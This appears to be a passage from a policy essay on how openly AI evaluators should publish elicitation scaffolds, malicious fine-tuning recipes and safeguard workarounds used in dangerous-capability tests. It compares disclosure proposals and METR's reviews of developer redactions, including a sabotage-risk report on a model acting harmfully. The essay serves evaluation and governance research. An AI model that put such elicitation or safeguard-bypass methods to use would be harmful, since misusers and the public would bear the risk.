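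ISED also favours openness, partly so that other researchers can find flaws in evaluations, but its exception for misuse tests could be very broad. It advises evaluators to withhold from the public every feature of the metrics, protocol and test set that could help malicious actors. Almost any scaffold that improves a hacking score could help them a little, so an evaluator who read this advice strictly would publish hardly any of the enhancements used in hacking tests. ISED also asks evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from each detail, which would support a narrower reading of the exception.

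### Restricted detail by default

The Forum bases its position on the fact that nobody can take back a published detail. Trusted experts who receive the details can still check and reproduce the result, and the evaluator can publish later if the risk turns out to be small. Shevlane and Dafoe's tentative conclusion about AI publication in general lends the Forum's position some independent support. Even Charnock and colleagues, who want outside evaluators to have more access to models, suggest that developers redact sensitive material from test transcripts if it isn't central to the results.

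The option to publish later is valuable only if someone uses it. The Frontier Model Forum expected its guidelines to change, but its *Publications* page showed no later edition of the tiers in September 2026, 18 months after the first. Secrecy can also lead to irreversible mistakes. If weak elicitation persuades a developer that a model is harmless, and nobody outside can see that the elicitation was weak, the developer may publish weights that it can never recall.

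Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, take a position between these two. Their research priorities came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR. They point out that a company or country may want to warn even its rivals when it finds that a new system poses a global risk of misuse. But they say that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, "could be sensitive to share".

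This distinction works for a fixed set of questions, because an evaluator can publish the questions and withhold the scaffold. It doesn't work when the test is meant to find the most a model can do. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score on Meta's buffer overflow tests is hard to interpret without knowing about the Naptime scaffold.

It is also unclear what kind of sensitivity Song and colleagues had in mind. The passage is about sharing between companies and countries, so they could have been concerned about commercial or national advantage as well as misuse. In the same passage they call for research into more reliable ways of eliciting harmful capabilities, so they evidently wanted more of these methods to be developed, regardless of who would have access to them.

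The table compares who would receive three kinds of detail under the more specific proposals.

| Detail | McCaslin and colleagues | ISED | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of a scaffold | The public, unless it is sensitive or proprietary | The public, unless it could help malicious users | Trusted networks |
| A working way around a safeguard | At least one independent party | The developer and trusted institutions | The developer and others who need it, until there is a fix or a set period has passed |
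| Fine-tuning data | The public gets a description | No specific advice | Only those responsible for safeguarding the model |

None of them would require evaluators to publish a working jailbreak. They disagree mainly about scaffolds and about how fully to describe fine-tuning.

### When disclosure depends on the result

The Forum lists enhancements among the items for which the test results may affect who should see the details. It reports that some experts want more transparency about every part of an evaluation when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum suggests that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general findings, such as the overall risk level.

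Readers need more detail to interpret a failure than a success, because a failure may reflect only a poor scaffold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out what a model can do. Developers may also be able to use weaker safeguards if they report that a model lacks a capability, which gives them a reason to stop testing early. Someone who wants to misuse a model usually learns less from a method that failed than from one that worked.

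OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss fit the pattern, since Wallace and colleagues reported a reassuring result and described the malicious fine-tuning behind it in the same paper. But OpenAI also named the scaffold it used to get an alarming result, when GPT-6 Astra broke into a web browser, so its practice doesn't follow a simple rule.

One problem with basing disclosure on a test's result is that readers can infer something about the result when developers withhold details. Suppose 20 of every 100 tests find a dangerous ability, and developers publish details of their enhancements after 90% of the reassuring results and 10% of the alarming ones. They would then withhold details for 26 tests, 18 of which found a dangerous ability.

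| Result | Details published | No details published |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring (80 tests) | 72 | 8 |
| Alarming (20 tests) | 2 | 18 |

A reader who finds no details can infer a 69% chance that the result was alarming (18 of the 26 results without details), up from 20% beforehand. If developers published details after only half of the reassuring results, the chance would be just 31% (18 of 58). Missing details are probably a weak signal at present, because developers so often omit them whatever the result, but they would become a stronger signal as reporting improved.

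Announcing the overall risk level, as the Forum suggests, removes much of this problem because readers then know that the model has crossed a threshold. But leaving one test out of an otherwise detailed report could still draw a misuser's attention to that test.

Another problem is that the result applies to one model, while the method may work on many. Suppose a fine-tuning recipe adds 15 points to a model's score on a test where 65% is the danger threshold. It raises this year's model from 40% to 55%, and the developer publishes the recipe because the score is still below the threshold. Next year's open model scores 55% without the recipe and 70% with it. The developer should have asked what the recipe would do for stronger models, since this model's score didn't measure that.

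Some results are inconclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI reported only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The Forum's brief doesn't cover such results, and the two reasons for result-dependent disclosure conflict here. Readers need the details to judge how uncertain the result is, but the method may be close to producing a dangerous ability. ISED suggests instead that the more impact and risk a system could have, the more evaluators should disclose. For a model that has crossed a threshold, this could call for more disclosure than the Forum would allow.

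Developers could at least decide what they will publish before they see the scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for more detail on one company's redaction criteria, set in advance "to avoid discretion". Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to explain their disclosure policy and how they handle the "file-drawer" problem, in which unwelcome results stay unpublished. They also mention cryptographic commitments, which would let a developer prove when it had made its plan. The developer privately writes down what it will test and disclose, then publishes a hash, a short code computed from the document. If it later releases the plan or shows it to a trusted reviewer, readers can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed, though this doesn't show that the plan was good.

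### Commercial secrecy

A developer may also withhold a scaffold because it took months to build and competitors would copy it. Both sides of the dispute allow for this. McCaslin and colleagues do not want STREAM to force developers to reveal proprietary methods, and the Forum gives "proprietary concerns" as one of its reasons for keeping fine-tuning data private.

Protecting a trade secret is legitimate, but it isn't a safety measure, and developers sometimes mention the two together. A company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* promises in one sentence to minimise information hazards and protect commercially sensitive information. When a detail is missing from that company's reports, readers can't tell which reason applies. A company that wants to protect a competitive advantage could let them assume the reason is safety.

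*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on what they disclose, found that they share less about their models' risks than about the models' capabilities, scoring 32% on risks. The index points out that good evaluation results help to market a product. Commercial motives could explain the gap, but cautious companies might also publish less about risks because that information is more likely to be hazardous.

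Outsiders can better judge why a developer withholds its scaffold by looking at whom it refuses. The risk of misuse is a reason to keep a scaffold from the public, but usually not from a government institute with secure facilities or a rival company's safety team. A developer worried about competition would withhold it from rivals above all. A developer that shows its scaffold to governments but never to other developers is probably protecting a commercial secret, though it may also want to limit leaks.

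Outsiders can also test a developer's safety reasons for withholding information by comparing what it withholds with what it publishes elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, recommends that its customers use the two settings that raised its ARC-AGI-3 score. If it cited safety in refusing to say whether it had used them in a hacking test, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that explanation. They would also have good reason to doubt a developer that said disclosing its token limit or number of attempts was hazardous.

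The most reliable evidence comes from someone who has read the withheld text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the complete report, including five passages it had removed from the public version. Anthropic had labelled four of the removals as protection of intellectual property and one as public safety. The review concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might itself act harmfully, rather than the risk that people might misuse it, but the same way of checking redactions would also work for enhancements.

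METR considered the labels broadly accurate in these five cases, so Anthropic had not presented a commercial secret as a safety measure. One of the four commercial passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR would have added "operational security" to the safety label. It thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

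METR's check covered only the passages Anthropic had marked as redacted, not whether Anthropic should have published other information it had shared in private correspondence. METR also asked whether the redactions affected any of its disagreements with the report. That question may matter more to readers than Anthropic's motive for redacting, because a redaction truthfully labelled as a trade secret can still leave out a detail that would change their minds.

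### The points on which the dispute turns

The two sides disagree partly about how much a published enhancement adds to what misusers can already do. Neither has measured this, and the known cases of attackers using public hacking agents don't settle it. Researchers could measure it by adapting the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system, as Song and colleagues explain. Everyone would have the same model, but half would read a report with full details of the enhancements and half a report with only a high-level description. Both groups would then attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. If they did equally well, it would be hard to justify withholding the details from people like the participants. The researchers would have to repeat the study as models improved.

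The case for restriction also depends on how well a few reviewers catch errors. OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss offer some evidence. Because the tests took so many resources, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods rather than repeat the tests. It gave METR a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier model. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One concerned an early version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, which OpenAI corrected before rerunning all the models.

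This review had limits that a public one would not. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR's discussion of OpenAI's criteria for High capability referred to differences between the draft and the final paper, and OpenAI asked METR to remove that reference. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions. METR also reports that OpenAI claimed to have internal thresholds for High biological capability but would not share them, even with METR.

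Reviewers can make their own influence easier to see. For example, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another Anthropic report, one written before it learned of planned changes and one written after, with an appendix on the differences.

Adding reviewers makes a leak more likely, but it also catches more errors. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw, a group of three would find it 49% of the time and a group of twenty 99% of the time. Reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same flaws, so the actual gain from adding reviewers is smaller. No one appears to have compared what a small group and the public find when given the same evaluation.

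The right level of transparency may also differ between biology and hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that the ability to find software flaws also helps defenders fix them. It would be consistent for an expert to want evaluators to publish their hacking scaffolds but restrict access to their virology training data. As of September 2026, the Forum had not published reporting tiers for cyber tests. McCaslin and colleagues think they could extend STREAM to hacking fairly easily, but the list of details that developers may withhold would probably have to change.

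Experts who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. If a published scaffold helps an attacker, people are harmed by a decision they had no part in. The same is true if secrecy hides a weak test and a developer releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The developer bears most of the commercial cost of disclosure and usually makes the decision.

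Suppose publishing a detail has a 1% chance of enabling an attack and a 2% chance of exposing an error that would otherwise have led to an equally bad attack. Someone who counts both harms equally would publish it. Someone who thinks helping to cause an attack is three times as bad as failing to prevent one would not, because 3 × 1% is more than 2%. Better evidence could change their estimates of the two probabilities, but not how they weigh the harms.
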